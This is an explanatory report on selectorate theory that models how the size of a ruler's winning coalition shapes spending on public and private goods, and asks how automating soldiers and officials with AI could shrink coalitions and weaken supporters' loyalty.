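# Selectorate theory and the size of ruling coalitions when AI replaces supporters

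## Whose support does a ruler need?

Selectorate theory is a political science theory of how leaders keep power and how the need to keep it shapes what they do. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They assume that leaders want to stay in office, and argue that a leader's conduct depends largely on how many people the leader has to keep loyal and how many others could take those people's places. They had kings, juntas and prime ministers in mind. But every ruler so far has also relied on soldiers, officials and technicians to do the work of ruling, and AI systems can now do some of that work. Whether this makes a ruler harder to remove depends on which people the ruler needed and what for.

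Madagascar is a recent case. In 2009 Andry Rajoelina overthrew President Marc Ravalomanana with the help of an army unit called CAPSAT, according to the BBC. CAPSAT is an unlikely unit to decide who rules, since it is made up of administrative and technical officers, according to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025). After more than two weeks of youth-led protests in 2025, its soldiers announced that they would refuse any order to shoot demonstrators, and on 11 October they joined the crowds in the capital. The next day the unit declared that it was taking control of all the country's forces. *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (allAfrica, 2026) recounts that Rajoelina left that day aboard a French military aircraft and that the military then installed CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, as president.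 Rajoelina had stayed in power through more than two weeks of protests but left about a day after CAPSAT joined them, though the unit might never have acted if thousands of people hadn't marched.

### Residents, selectorate and winning coalition

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) divide a country into three nested groups. The largest is the residents, everyone who lives there. The selectorate (S) is the residents who have an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the leader could bring any of them into a coalition. The winning coalition (W) is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. S and W also stand for the number of people in each group.

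A leader always faces a challenger who wants the job. To get it, the challenger must both draw off enough of the leader's supporters that the rest are too few to hold power and assemble a winning coalition of his own. A leader who can prevent either one stays in power.

The criteria for belonging to the selectorate vary from country to country. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, list birth and lineage, special skills or knowledge, wealth, sex and age among the usual ones. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which sets the theory out in full, notes that membership raises a person's chance of joining a winning coalition above zero, and in democracies to as much as one in two.

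Three leaders who lost power within three weeks of one another in the autumn of 1964 illustrate how selectorates and winning coalitions vary in size. In Moscow, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues at the top of the Communist Party removed him. The party had millions of members, any of whom might in principle rise, but only a small circle could install or remove the leader, so the dictatorship had a large selectorate (S) and a small winning coalition (W). In Saudi Arabia, senior princes, backed by leading clerics, deposed King Saud in favour of his half-brother Faisal. Both S and W were small there, because the selectorate was little more than the royal family and the coalition was a part of it. In Britain, voters turned out Alec Douglas-Home's Conservative government. The selectorate was the whole electorate, and the winning coalition was however many of those voters a party needed for a majority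 in Parliament.

The Soviet case shows how hard it can be to count a selectorate. Soviet adults could vote, but only to approve candidates the Party had picked. In a Harvard talk published as the Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita used "nominal selectorate" for everyone with at least a legal say, which would include all those voters. A stricter count includes only party members. The critique *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether either concept is much use in dictatorships without working rules of succession.

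Leaders hold their coalitions together with rewards. Private goods, such as a state-granted monopoly, a well-paid post, a licence or a share of the bribes, go only to coalition members. Public goods, such as national security, clean water and the rule of law, benefit all residents, whether or not they support the leader. Leaders keep whatever they do not have to spend on these goods.

Most real policies mix the two. An army protects everyone, but a defence contract can go to the best bidder or to a friend of the minister. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take another example from the political scientist Robert Bates. Many African governments set up boards that bought farmers' whole crop at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then offered cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation to keep production going. A better price would have helped every farmer, whereas subsidies let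 the government choose which farmers to help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built a formal model to determine when a leader will prefer one kind of spending to the other.

### Two numbers in place of two labels

The Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia can both be called autocracies, but they differed in who could replace a ruler's supporters. Khrushchev's colleagues could be replaced from a party of millions, while a Saudi prince's possible replacements were his relatives. In selectorate theory, that difference matters a good deal for how loyal a supporter will be, and the word "autocracy" hides it. *The Logic of Political Survival* therefore describes every government by the sizes of its winning coalition (W) and selectorate (S). The book acknowledges that these measures "sacrifice detail and precision", but they allow monarchies, juntas, one-party states and democracies to be compared on the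 same two scales. Companies can be compared on them too, since shareholders also have a vote on who leads.

*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) disputes the statistics behind selectorate theory but summarises its claim fairly: most of democracy's effects come from the size of the winning coalition, which is a simpler concept than democracy and easier to measure. The basic model also simplifies severely by giving every member of the selectorate the same weight, so a field marshal counts for exactly as much as a junior delegate.

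Describing a government by the number of people it depends on is useful for thinking about AI mainly because that number can change gradually. It can fall while the country still holds elections and is still called a democracy.

The size of the winning coalition (W), the smallest group whose support is enough to hold power, is often lower than it looks. A leader needs about half the voters in a direct presidential election between two candidates, but can need far fewer under first-past-the-post, where each district elects one member of parliament and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose a country has two parties and 100 districts of 1,000 voters each. A party needs 51 districts to govern and 501 votes to win each one, so 25,551 of the 100,000 voters are enough if they live in the right districts. With three evenly matched parties, 334 votes can win a district, and the total falls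 to about 17,000. No party's votes are spread this efficiently, and real winners get far more. But W includes only the votes needed to win, so it leaves out the winning party's votes in districts it loses and any beyond the 501st in districts it wins.

Under proportional representation, by contrast, a party's share of seats roughly follows its share of the vote, so a governing majority usually rests on parties that together won close to half the votes (Miller 2016, *Electoral Systems, Party Systems, and Parliamentary Government Formation*).

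Voting in blocs can shrink W much further. After American-backed forces drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan, Hamid Karzai's interim government depended on the support of tribal leaders. *The Logic of Political Survival* predicted that bloc voting would dominate any elections that followed. Where villagers vote as their tribal leader directs, a president needs to satisfy only that leader, so W may be in the hundreds even when millions of people vote.

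### Where the theory came from

Selectorate theory grew out of an attempt to explain why democracies so rarely fight each other. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999) argues that a leader with a large winning coalition needs successful policy to stay in power, and so puts extra resources into any war and starts only wars that look winnable. It concludes that two such leaders are unattractive targets for each other. A companion paper on domestic politics, *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (1999), asks why some systems are more prone to policy failure and why autocrats create mass political systems at all.

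The 2002 paper gave the general model. *The Logic of Political Survival* (MIT Press, 2003) expanded it into a book about why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith rewrote the argument for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the version best known outside political science. Its publisher summarizes the argument as the claim that governments "do not differ in kind", only in the number of their essential supporters.

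### Needing someone's work and needing their support

W and S leave out most of the people a ruler relies on. Farmers, dockers and nurses in a dictatorship keep the country running but usually have no say in who leads it. Gallagher and Hanson point out that in the 2003 version of the theory, people outside the selectorate have power over the ruler only because they can work less if taxes rise too high, which reduces the ruler's revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, later added the possibility that residents rebel. Even in this model, ordinary residents produce the income that the ruler taxes, whereas the ruler falls if even one coalition member sides with the challenger.

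A ruler can need a person for that person's work, which is functional dependence, or because the person's defection could put a rival in power, which is coalition membership. People often confuse the two, usually by saying that no ruler can govern alone, which is true but does not tell us who can remove a ruler. To help distinguish the two kinds of need, we can ask what happens to the ruler if the person stops working, and what happens if the person keeps working just as well but backs a rival.

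A dictator depends on tax clerks to do their work. If they all stopped, revenue would stop coming in and the dictator would soon have trouble paying anyone. But a clerk who privately wants a new ruler poses no danger to the current one while still collecting all the taxes due.

A ruler can need the work of an engineer at the capital's power station without needing the engineer's political support. Few people can do the job, and a blackout would hurt the ruler within hours, so the ruler may well pay the engineer handsomely. This pay looks like the private goods that coalition members receive, but it buys electricity rather than political support. An engineer who keeps the lights on but prefers a rival does not threaten the ruler, because one engineer's preference cannot put a rival in office. The distinction would be less clear if all the country's engineers went on strike when a rival made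 a bid for power and promised to restore electricity only for that rival. They would then be acting much like members of a coalition, though this would require organisation and a rival to organise around.

A general can usually cause trouble for a ruler either by withdrawing labour or by defecting. CAPSAT did both within a week. Its soldiers withdrew their labour when they refused to shoot, and the unit defected when it claimed command of the armed forces and its own commander became president. Rank alone does not guarantee this power, so a general with a desk job and no troops may belong to the selectorate but not to the winning coalition.

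A pensioner who votes in a closely fought British district does no work for the government, so its output does not depend on her. Her vote can still help put the opposition in office. If the tax clerk lived next door, his vote would give him the same power, and his job at the tax office would add nothing to it.

Software that assesses taxes or runs a power station lets a ruler do without clerks and engineers, but it doesn't change the size of the winning coalition (W) if those people were never in it. Pensioners keep their votes, which count for as much as before as long as the government still obeys election results. A general is harder to place because his seat in the coalition comes from his job. He can hand power to a rival only because soldiers obey him. If machines replace the soldiers and take orders directly from the ruler, the general loses both his job and his seat. But somebody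 still has to build and maintain those machines and hold the access codes. W may therefore shrink, or the few people who could turn the machines over to a rival may take the general's place.

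## How does coalition size decide what a ruler provides?

Suppose a leader has $1,000 to spend on staying in power. She can buy a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country, or she can divide the money among the members of her winning coalition. If the coalition has ten members, each gets $100, which they prefer to the public good. If it has a hundred members, each gets only $10, and they prefer the public good. Her best choice changes at fifty members, where each share equals the $20 that the public good is worth. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this example to show why the size of the coalition (W) matters.

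The example leaves out how much of the $1,000 she must spend. If $300 were enough to keep her supporters, she could pocket the other $700. The amount she must spend depends on what a rival could offer them.

### What a challenger can offer

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) set out the version of the model used here, and *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) restates it. In each period, which we can think of as a year, the incumbent names a coalition of W people and offers them a package of public and private goods. A challenger then names a coalition of the same size, which must include at least one of the incumbent's supporters, and makes his own offer. If any of her supporters prefers his offer, he replaces her. Otherwise she delivers her package and keeps whatever is left of the budget.

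The challenger gets nothing if he fails, so he offers to spend the entire budget in his first year, in whatever mix his supporters like best. The incumbent could match this only by spending everything too.

Her advantage lies in the years after that. In the model, every leader likes or trusts some people more than others, perhaps because they share a home town or a religion. This preference is called affinity. The incumbent has already built her coalition from the people she likes best, and they know it. Nobody knows the challenger's affinities until he is in office. He will take anyone's help to gain power, but will then rebuild his coalition around the W people he likes best. Every member of the selectorate (S) is equally likely to be one of them, so a supporter who helped him take power has only a W/S chance of staying in the coalition. With 100 places and a selectorate of a million, that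 is one in 10,000.

A challenger can promise supporters a permanent place in his coalition, but nobody can make him keep the promise. He will want to break it as soon as he knows whom he prefers, so a sensible supporter ignores it.

### The least the incumbent must pay

Let g be the quantity of public goods the incumbent provides and z the quantity of private goods she gives each coalition member. A member values these at v(g) and u(z). The challenger's best first-year offer is ĝ and ẑ. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight people give to next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.5, a reward next year counts for half as much as the same reward now, and a reward the year after that for a quarter. All future years together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one.

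A supporter who stays gets v(g) + u(z) this year and every year after. A supporter who defects gets v(ĝ) + u(ẑ) this year. From then on the new leader is in the same position as the old one and provides the same package as she did. The defector still enjoys the public goods but receives the private goods only with probability W/S. Future public goods are therefore worth the same either way and cancel out. The incumbent survives if

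v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

The third term on the left is the value of the place in the coalition that a defector would probably lose. The larger it is, the less the incumbent has to pay this year. It includes only private goods, because a supporter who defects still benefits from public goods such as clean water.

She wants to pay as little as this condition allows, so she chooses the cheapest package that makes the two sides equal. She can spend the rest of the budget, called her discretionary resources, as she likes.

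### A worked example

The following example is this report's simplification of the published model. The budget, B, is fixed, whereas in the 2008 model public goods also raise the government's income. A unit of public goods (g) costs p, and a unit of private goods (z) costs 1 for each member who receives it. A member's utility is √g + √z. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the same square roots in their numerical examples. The square roots give diminishing returns, so a member needs four times as much of either good to get twice as much utility from it.

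We start with the challenger, who maximises √g + √z while spending pg + Wz = B. In the best mix, an extra dollar adds as much utility through public goods as through private ones:

1/(2p√g) = 1/(2W√z), so √g/√z = W/p

Putting this ratio into the budget gives ĝ = BW/[p(W + p)] and ẑ = Bp/[W(W + p)]. The value of his offer to each supporter, V, is then

V = √ĝ + √ẑ = √[B(W + p)/(Wp)]

The incumbent has to match V, but she gets extra credit for private goods. Adding up the terms in √z in her survival condition, they count k times, where

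k = 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) = (1 − δW/S)/(1 − δ)

So she needs √g + k√z = V, and she wants to reach it at the lowest cost, pg + Wz. An extra dollar must again do equal good on either side:

1/(2p√g) = k/(2W√z), so √z = (kp/W)√g

Substituting this into √g + k√z = V gives

√g = VW/(W + k²p) and √z = Vkp/(W + k²p)

If we square these and multiply by the prices, spending on public goods (pg) stands to spending on private goods (Wz) as W stands to k²p. The two add up to V²Wp/(W + k²p). Replacing V² with B(W + p)/(Wp) gives the two results we need:

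Share of the budget that the incumbent spends = (W + p)/(W + k²p)

Share of that spending that goes on public goods = W/(W + k²p)

The table uses p = 1,000, S = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.5. The percentages hold for any budget, but the last column is for a budget of $1 billion a year.

| Coalition size (W) | Leader keeps | Public goods | Private goods | Private goods per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 0.7% | 26% | $2.6 million |
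| 10,000 | 21% | 56% | 22% | $22,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 99% | 0.4% | $9 |

In the smallest coalition, the challenger's offer includes about $9.1 million for each supporter in his first year. The incumbent pays each supporter $2.6 million a year, and none of them leave. With δ at 0.5, all future years together count as much as the present one, so a secure $2.6 million a year is worth twice as much as a single payment of $2.6 million. Because of diminishing returns, a single payment would have to be four times as large, or about $10.5 million, to match the secure yearly income. The challenger's $9.1 million falls short, and the additional public goods he offers only just make up the difference. This is also why the incumbent keeps about three quarters of the budget, and with these numbers she cannot keep more than 75%, however small the coalition.

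These percentages depend heavily on δ, and 0.5 is low if a period is a year. If δ is 0.9, the leader keeps 99% of the budget with a coalition of 100, 90% with 10,000 and 5.5% with 500,000. More patient supporters care more about keeping their places, so they accept less now. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the same in their general model and concluded that patience "is not a virtue". With either value, the leader keeps less as the coalition grows.

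The example also departs from the published model in how the leader chooses. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, she sets this year's package while taking future packages as given, so she gets no credit this year for the private goods she will hand out later. She divides her spending between public and private goods in the ratio W to p. The example follows the derivation in Zeilberger, where present and future packages move together, as if she chose a standing policy. This shifts her spending towards private goods. The difference is largest for mid-sized coalitions. At W = 10,000, she would keep 16% of the budget under the published rule instead of 21%, and spend 77% on public goods instead of 56%. The other two rows would hardly change.

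### Why private goods become a poor way to buy support

A new sewer costs the same whether the leader needs to please a hundred people or half a million, but a cash bonus for every supporter costs 5,000 times as much in the second case. Private goods therefore get more expensive as the coalition grows, while the cost of public goods stays the same.

The leader in the example spends nearly as much on private goods with 10,000 supporters as with 100, but each supporter's share drops from $2.6 million to $22,000. With 500,000 supporters, each gets $9 a year, which is unlikely to keep anyone loyal. She could double that share for about $4.5 million, but her supporters would benefit more if she spent the money on roads or courts. These would also benefit the other half of the selectorate and everyone outside it, though she gains nothing from that.

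A leader who switches to public goods loses her hold over her supporters, because they can no longer lose much by leaving. A larger coalition also gives defectors better odds of a place under the challenger, but in the example this matters much less. The chance of a place rises from one in 10,000 at W = 100 to one in 100 at W = 10,000, which lowers k only from 2.00 to 1.99. Almost all of the fall in the leader's share, from 73% to 21%, comes from the rising cost of private goods. Even at W = 500,000, where a defector has an even chance of a place, the leader would keep only about 0.6% if k were still 2.

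People outside the coalition receive only public goods. Spending on them rises from $6.5 million to $564 million as the coalition's size, W, grows from 100 to 10,000, and to $993 million at 500,000. More than half of the possible increase therefore comes by the time the leader needs the support of 1% of the selectorate, which is still far from democracy.

I would not read much into that 1%, since it depends on the price of public goods. 

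With p = 100,000, a leader who needed 10,000 supporters would again keep 73% of the budget and spend only 0.7% on public goods. As long as the coalition is a small part of the selectorate, the split depends almost entirely on the ratio of W to p. There is no obvious way to measure p for a real country, so we can use the model to predict which way a shrinking coalition pushes a ruler, but not how small the coalition has to get before public services collapse.

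### If the assumptions fail

The basic model assumes that all coalition members have equal weight, the same tastes and the same pay. In a real junta, the commander of the capital's garrison may matter more than fifty provincial colonels, and the leader will pay him accordingly. A coalition of 100 in which any three members could bring her down may behave more like a coalition of three. W still predicts the direction of change in what she provides if she comes to need more people of every kind, but it can mislead when she replaces many weak supporters with a few strong ones.

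What a ruler provides also depends on supporters' tastes. Supporters who share a region, religion or trade may want things that benefit all of them and few others, such as a motorway through their province. Economists call these club goods. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the core assumptions of selectorate theory do not clearly imply that leaders with large coalitions rely on public goods. They attribute that prediction to a few odd modelling choices, and think such leaders may be more likely to provide club goods. The worked example suggests why. If a club good costs no more than a public good and is worth as much to supporters, the leader should always choose the club good, because supporters who desert her could lose it. This seems to me a serious problem for the claim that large coalitions are good for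 everyone, but less serious for the claim that small ones are bad for outsiders.

The formulas also stop working once W exceeds half the selectorate. In the 2002 version of the model, if a challenger needs 900,000 people out of a million, the incumbent can block the challenge by keeping the support of 100,001. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that raising W further reduces the number of people the incumbent has to please, so she shifts back towards private goods and keeps more for herself. They think this may be why systems with such a large W are rare.

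The model also treats W as fixed, although the leader has a strong incentive to reduce it. Cutting her coalition from 10,000 to 100 would raise her take from $212 million to $732 million a year. Whether her supporters would gain from a smaller coalition depends on its current size. In the worked example, a member is worst off when W is about 2,000. Above that size, members gain if the coalition grows, because the leader has to work harder for them. When W is already below 2,000, shrinking the coalition benefits those who keep their places, because they share the private goods with fewer people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find the same pattern in their own example, with the turning point at 377 members in a selectorate of 10,000.

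Even so, members of a small coalition usually oppose a purge, because they do not know who will survive it and have far more to lose than to gain. A leader therefore has to carry it out before they can react. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979 and six days later called the country's leading officials to a meeting, where he announced that he had discovered a plot. He read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one at a time, and the remaining officials began to cheer as they realised they were safe. Of the 68 people named, 22 were later executed.

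People outside the coalition can also force changes, which the basic model ignores. Once they can rebel, a larger coalition does not always mean more public goods. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, the leader faced a serious threat of revolution only if coalition size (W) was between 39 and 662. People had too little freedom to organise under a smaller coalition and were fairly content under a larger one. Within that range, a leader with fewer than about 494 supporters did best by cutting public goods, especially those that help opponents organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. A leader with more supporters did best by providing more public goods. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) combines coups, mass uprisings and shocks such as a leader's illness in one model, with purges and democratisation among the possible responses.

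The basic model assumes that leaders want only office and money. If they want something else, the model still gives the minimum they must provide, but it no longer predicts how they will use the rest. A ruler with a coalition of 100 could spend her 73% on palaces, a war or clean water, and her supporters would have no reason to stop her as long as she kept paying them. A ruler with a coalition of 500,000 has almost nothing left to spend as she chooses. A ruler's own goals therefore affect a country more when her coalition is smaller.

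*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), the newest version of the model, assumes that leaders also want to be surrounded by people they like and trust. A new leader does not yet know who these people are, and her supporters all try to seem likeable. As she finds out, she replaces the ones she dislikes. Those who remain feel safer and become more loyal, so she can provide less the longer she stays in office.

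The model by Melnick and colleagues also allows leaders to lose power. In the basic model, the incumbent can always afford a package that secures another year in office, which wrongly implies that Rajoelina would still be president of Madagascar. The basic model shows how much a leader must spend to stay in power but cannot explain why any leader fails to spend it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that discretionary resources act as a reserve for emergencies, which would make rulers with small coalitions harder to remove. That is plausible, but they describe it as speculation, and it does not follow from their equations.

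Finally, the leader can keep part of the budget only if her supporters believe she will go on rewarding them. If they felt as unsure of their places under her as under the challenger, k would be 1 and she would have to spend the whole budget, as Zeilberger shows for the published model. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, doubts that an absolute ruler's promises deserve this trust, since any leader is tempted to stop paying past supporters once they have done their work. In Myerson's model, a leader whom nobody can hold to account can recruit only limited support, and she does better if she organises her supporters into a court that can depose her.

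## Why do supporters stay loyal, and would they if machines could replace them?

A supporter accepts less from the incumbent than a rival offers, because he has only a W/S chance of keeping a place in the coalition under the rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the loyalty norm, although in their model supporters stay out of self-interest rather than duty. The norm is strongest when the coalition is small, because a defector is then more likely to lose his place and the place is worth more.

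*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators now rely on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them, and warns that a dictator could escape this dependence by building a military and police force of robots that always obey. AI might make supporters replaceable by letting more people do their jobs, or by doing the jobs itself so that the ruler needs nobody in them. Either change helps the ruler, though by very different amounts. But supporters who see the change coming have less reason to stay loyal, which hurts the ruler.

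### More candidates or fewer posts

Suppose planning software lets any competent captain do a general's work. The ruler still needs a general but has many more officers to choose from. This enlarges the selectorate (S) but not the winning coalition (W).

Enlarging the selectorate would gain the ruler almost nothing in the worked example. With 10,000 supporters and a selectorate of a million, she keeps 21.2% of the budget. If the selectorate grew without limit, she would keep 21.4%. A defector already has a 99% chance of losing his place, so more competition would give him little extra reason to stay loyal.

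Expanding the selectorate helps the leader much more when the coalition makes up a large part of it. With 10,000 supporters drawn from a selectorate of 20,000, the leader keeps 10.2%. Expanding the selectorate to 100,000 raises her share to 19.2%. A junta that recruits only from one officer corps would therefore gain a lot by admitting outsiders, and the same logic may explain why one-party states enrol millions of members who will never come near power. A dictator with a mass party has already taken most of this gain. This reasoning assumes that W/S has an effect of its own, which is hard to test separately from the effect of W.

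Now suppose machines do the work of 9,900 of the 10,000 supporters and obey the ruler directly, so she needs only 100 people. Her share rises to 73%. The machines do not join the selectorate, because she doesn't have to outbid a rival for their support.

The leader keeps 73% once things have settled. That figure assumes that the remaining 100 supporters feel entirely safe, even though they have just watched machines replace 99% of their colleagues.

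### Supporters who doubt they will be kept

The basic model assumes that a loyal supporter keeps his place for as long as the leader survives. To relax this, let ρ be the chance that he will still be receiving private goods in each later year. We can imagine that the ruler will decide next year, once and for all, whom to replace with machines. The number k, which measures how heavily private goods count in a supporter's decision to stay, becomes

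k = 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (ρ − W/S)

where δ is again the weight people give to next year compared with this one. The rest of the worked example stays the same, with δ at 0.5. The table gives the share of the budget that the leader keeps.

| Chance of still being paid (ρ) | 10,000 supporters | 100 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 73% |
| 90% | 19% | 70% |
| 50% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 2% | 16% |

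A ruler with 10,000 supporters loses about half her share if they think they have an even chance of being dropped. She would still keep a large share if her supporters were more patient. If δ is 0.9, her share falls from 90% to 72%.

The leader still does better by cutting the coalition to 100 than by keeping 10,000 secure supporters, unless the 100 who remain think their chance of being kept is below about 14%.

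In the coalition of 100, a 50% chance of being dropped raises each member's pay from $2.6 million to $4.5 million a year on a budget of $1 billion. In the coalition of 10,000, the leader spends the additional money on public goods instead and cuts each member's pay from $22,000 to $16,000, because promised pay does little to secure the loyalty of people who doubt they will get it. That cut depends on the example's assumption that she chooses one standing policy, and under the published rule pay would rise slightly.

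A supporter can lose his job without losing his income, so the ruler might automate a ministry and promise the minister a pension for life. The promise would bring ρ back towards 100% if he believed it. But he knows she would have no reason to keep paying someone she no longer needed, so her promise would be no more credible than the challenger's.

In the extreme case, where insiders feel no safer under the incumbent than under a rival, the incumbent has to match the rival's whole offer. Zeilberger finds that this effect is largest when the coalition is small and fades as it grows, because a democratic leader, who depends on a large coalition, already had little left to keep. Zeilberger also concludes that insiders who expect to survive may have reason to permit purges, or even to destabilise their own ranks, because the ruler has to pay more to people who feel insecure.

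Insiders can demand compensation only for a danger they see coming. That explains the apparent exception of Saddam Hussein's purge, which terrified the officials who survived it but gave them no time to bargain.

Stalin's later victims had plenty of warning, yet the Soviet Union did not become generous with public goods under him. Zeilberger acknowledges this apparent contradiction and suggests, among other explanations, that purges may have weakened potential challengers. That explanation seems the most important, because in the model a rival can always make a supporter an offer, whereas under Stalin even listening to such an offer could be fatal.

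AI might give other rulers the same protection with less bloodshed. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes how software could notice when a local official's spending or contacts change. The ruler would then depend less on informants, who may have their own aims. If a ruler can detect every approach from a rival, frightened supporters have nobody to defect to, and she can pay them much less than the table implies.

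### Dying leaders and new leaders

There is no record yet of how a coalition behaves when it expects machines to replace it. Supporters of a dying ruler are in a similar position, because the ruler cannot reward them after death and the successor will probably choose other supporters.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, tested whether such supporters desert. They used obituaries and other records to find out what killed leaders who died within ten years of leaving office, and separated chronic illnesses such as cancer, which close advisers would probably notice, from sudden ones. In the year a chronic illness would kill them, leaders were nearly four times as likely as healthy leaders to lose power to domestic opponents. They cite the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 as chronically ill rulers whose supporters may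 have stood aside and let a mass movement win.

Economic growth was about two percentage points higher in the last year of a chronically ill leader's life. This fits the idea that such leaders work harder to buy support, and it is some evidence against the alternative that they fall because they govern badly.

Two other results fit less well. Leaders close to death from other natural causes also faced about 2.5 times the usual risk, although their supporters should have had less warning, and the two estimates' margins of error overlap widely. Illness should also matter most in small coalitions, where supporters have the most private goods to lose, but the estimated difference between small and large coalitions was slight, with a margin of error several times its size. The study gives good evidence that leaders near death are vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that the loss of private goods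 is the reason.

New leaders offer another comparison, because their supporters don't yet know who will keep a place. Fidel Castro appointed 21 ministers after taking power in Cuba in 1959, and six had lost their posts by the end of 1960. In the model by Melnick and colleagues, a new leader likes a fraction a of her supporters, and each year has a probability q of recognising any one of those she dislikes, whom she then replaces. A supporter who has survived for t years faces this chance of losing his place in the next one:

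q(1 − a)(1 − q)^t / [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^t]

If the leader likes half of her supporters and q is 30%, a supporter has a 15% chance of losing his place in the first year. The chance falls to about 4% after five years and below 1% after ten, because the longer he has lasted, the more likely it is that she likes him.

As a supporter's position becomes more secure, the leader cuts his rewards, but by less than she could, because she also wants to improve her chances of staying in power. Supporters with a secure future are also more willing to put down an uprising. This deters people from rebelling, so she has less need to please them with public goods. The rewards she still provides therefore shift towards private goods, even as she becomes harder to remove.

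Melnick and colleagues tested the predictions about rewards on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. They used expert ratings of how fairly governments provide public services, how freely people can assemble and how corrupt the public sector is, with corruption as a proxy for private goods. The three ratings combined fell by about 13% of a standard deviation between a leader's first and tenth years, but differed by about a full standard deviation between a fairly small coalition and a fairly large one. Coalition size is therefore a much better guide to what a government provides than the leader's time in office.

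Long-serving leaders may also differ from those who fall quickly. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with the same leader in other years, freedom of assembly still fell and torture still rose. The other results pointed in the predicted direction but were no longer statistically significant. This test is demanding because most leaders serve only a few years, but it comes closest to showing whether a leader gives less as supporters grow more secure. None of the measures records what insiders receive.

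The study of leaders' health found that in countries with small coalitions, the risk of losing office under the existing rules fell steeply over time, while the risk of a coup or uprising stayed roughly constant. If insiders had simply become more loyal, coups should have become rarer too.

Still, the model by Melnick and colleagues suggests that when an established ruler starts to automate, her supporters could be back in the position of a new leader's supporters. A man who has served her for twenty years knows that she likes him, but not whether she would keep him if a machine could do his job.

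Better surveillance could have the opposite effect after a risky first year. If software raised q from 30% to 90%, a supporter's chance of losing his place would be 45% in the first year but below 1% by the third. A new ruler would become as safe as a long-serving one much sooner. The model assumes that she never mistakes a friend for an enemy. If the software regularly flagged loyal people as disloyal, nobody would ever feel secure.

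### What if the rival would automate too?

Supporters who fear that the incumbent will replace them with machines may fear the same of her rival, but this does little to restore the loyalty norm. In the earlier example of a coalition of 10,000, where each supporter has an even chance of being dropped, a defector has a 1% chance of a place under a rival who would not automate and a 0.5% chance under one who would. The leader's share is 10.0% in the first case and 10.1% in the second. It rises so little because supporters expected little from the rival even without automation.

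The rival's plans matter more in a small selectorate. If the 10,000 supporters come from a selectorate of 20,000, a defector has an even chance of a place under a rival who would not automate. A supporter with an even chance of being dropped by the incumbent is then no safer staying, so the incumbent has to spend the entire budget. If the rival would also automate half the places, the incumbent can keep 5% of it, still only about half of what she would keep if her supporters felt secure.

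Whether the ruler survives the change can also depend on what a rival plans to do. Suppose all 10,000 supporters know that from next year the ruler will need only 100 people, whom she will choose from among them, so each has a 1% chance of staying. If any rival would also keep only 100, she can stay in power by spending 97% of the budget this year. That leaves her 3% this year instead of her usual 21%, but she keeps 73% in every later year.

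If the leader's supporters believed that a rival would keep the coalition at 10,000, she could not keep their loyalty even by spending her whole budget. Nearly all of them expect to lose their private goods whoever wins, so they would compare the public goods each would provide. The rival would spend 56% of the budget on public goods, while she would soon spend less than 1%.

But the rival would have trouble convincing the supporters that he won't automate. Once in office, he could raise his own share from 21% to 73% by doing so, which makes his promise no more credible than a promise of a permanent place in his coalition. They might believe him if the machines were unlikely to survive the fight for power, or if only people loyal to the incumbent could operate the machines.

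The incumbent can also keep her supporters from knowing that the year is the last, which is cheaper than paying them through it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that secrecy is a ruler's best response to serious illness, since supporters demand more only once they suspect it. A fleet of drones is harder to hide than an illness, but a ruler can buy it to guard the border and decide later where else to use it.

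## How good is the evidence for the theory?

Researchers can't directly observe how many people's support a ruler needs, so they infer the size of this winning coalition (W), usually from a country's institutions. Countries that score high on these measures tend to have better public services and less corruption. But most of them are also rich democracies, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size makes the difference. The measures are weakest for dictatorships, where AI seems most likely to change whom a ruler needs.

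### The measures in the 2003 book

*The Logic of Political Survival* took most of its data from Polity, a dataset that scores how countries choose their leaders and how freely people compete for power. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) describes how W is calculated. A country gets one point if its regime is not military, one if its chief executive did not inherit the post or win it in a rigged, unopposed election, one if the post is reasonably open to outsiders, and one if it has competitive parties. The total is divided by four, so W can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

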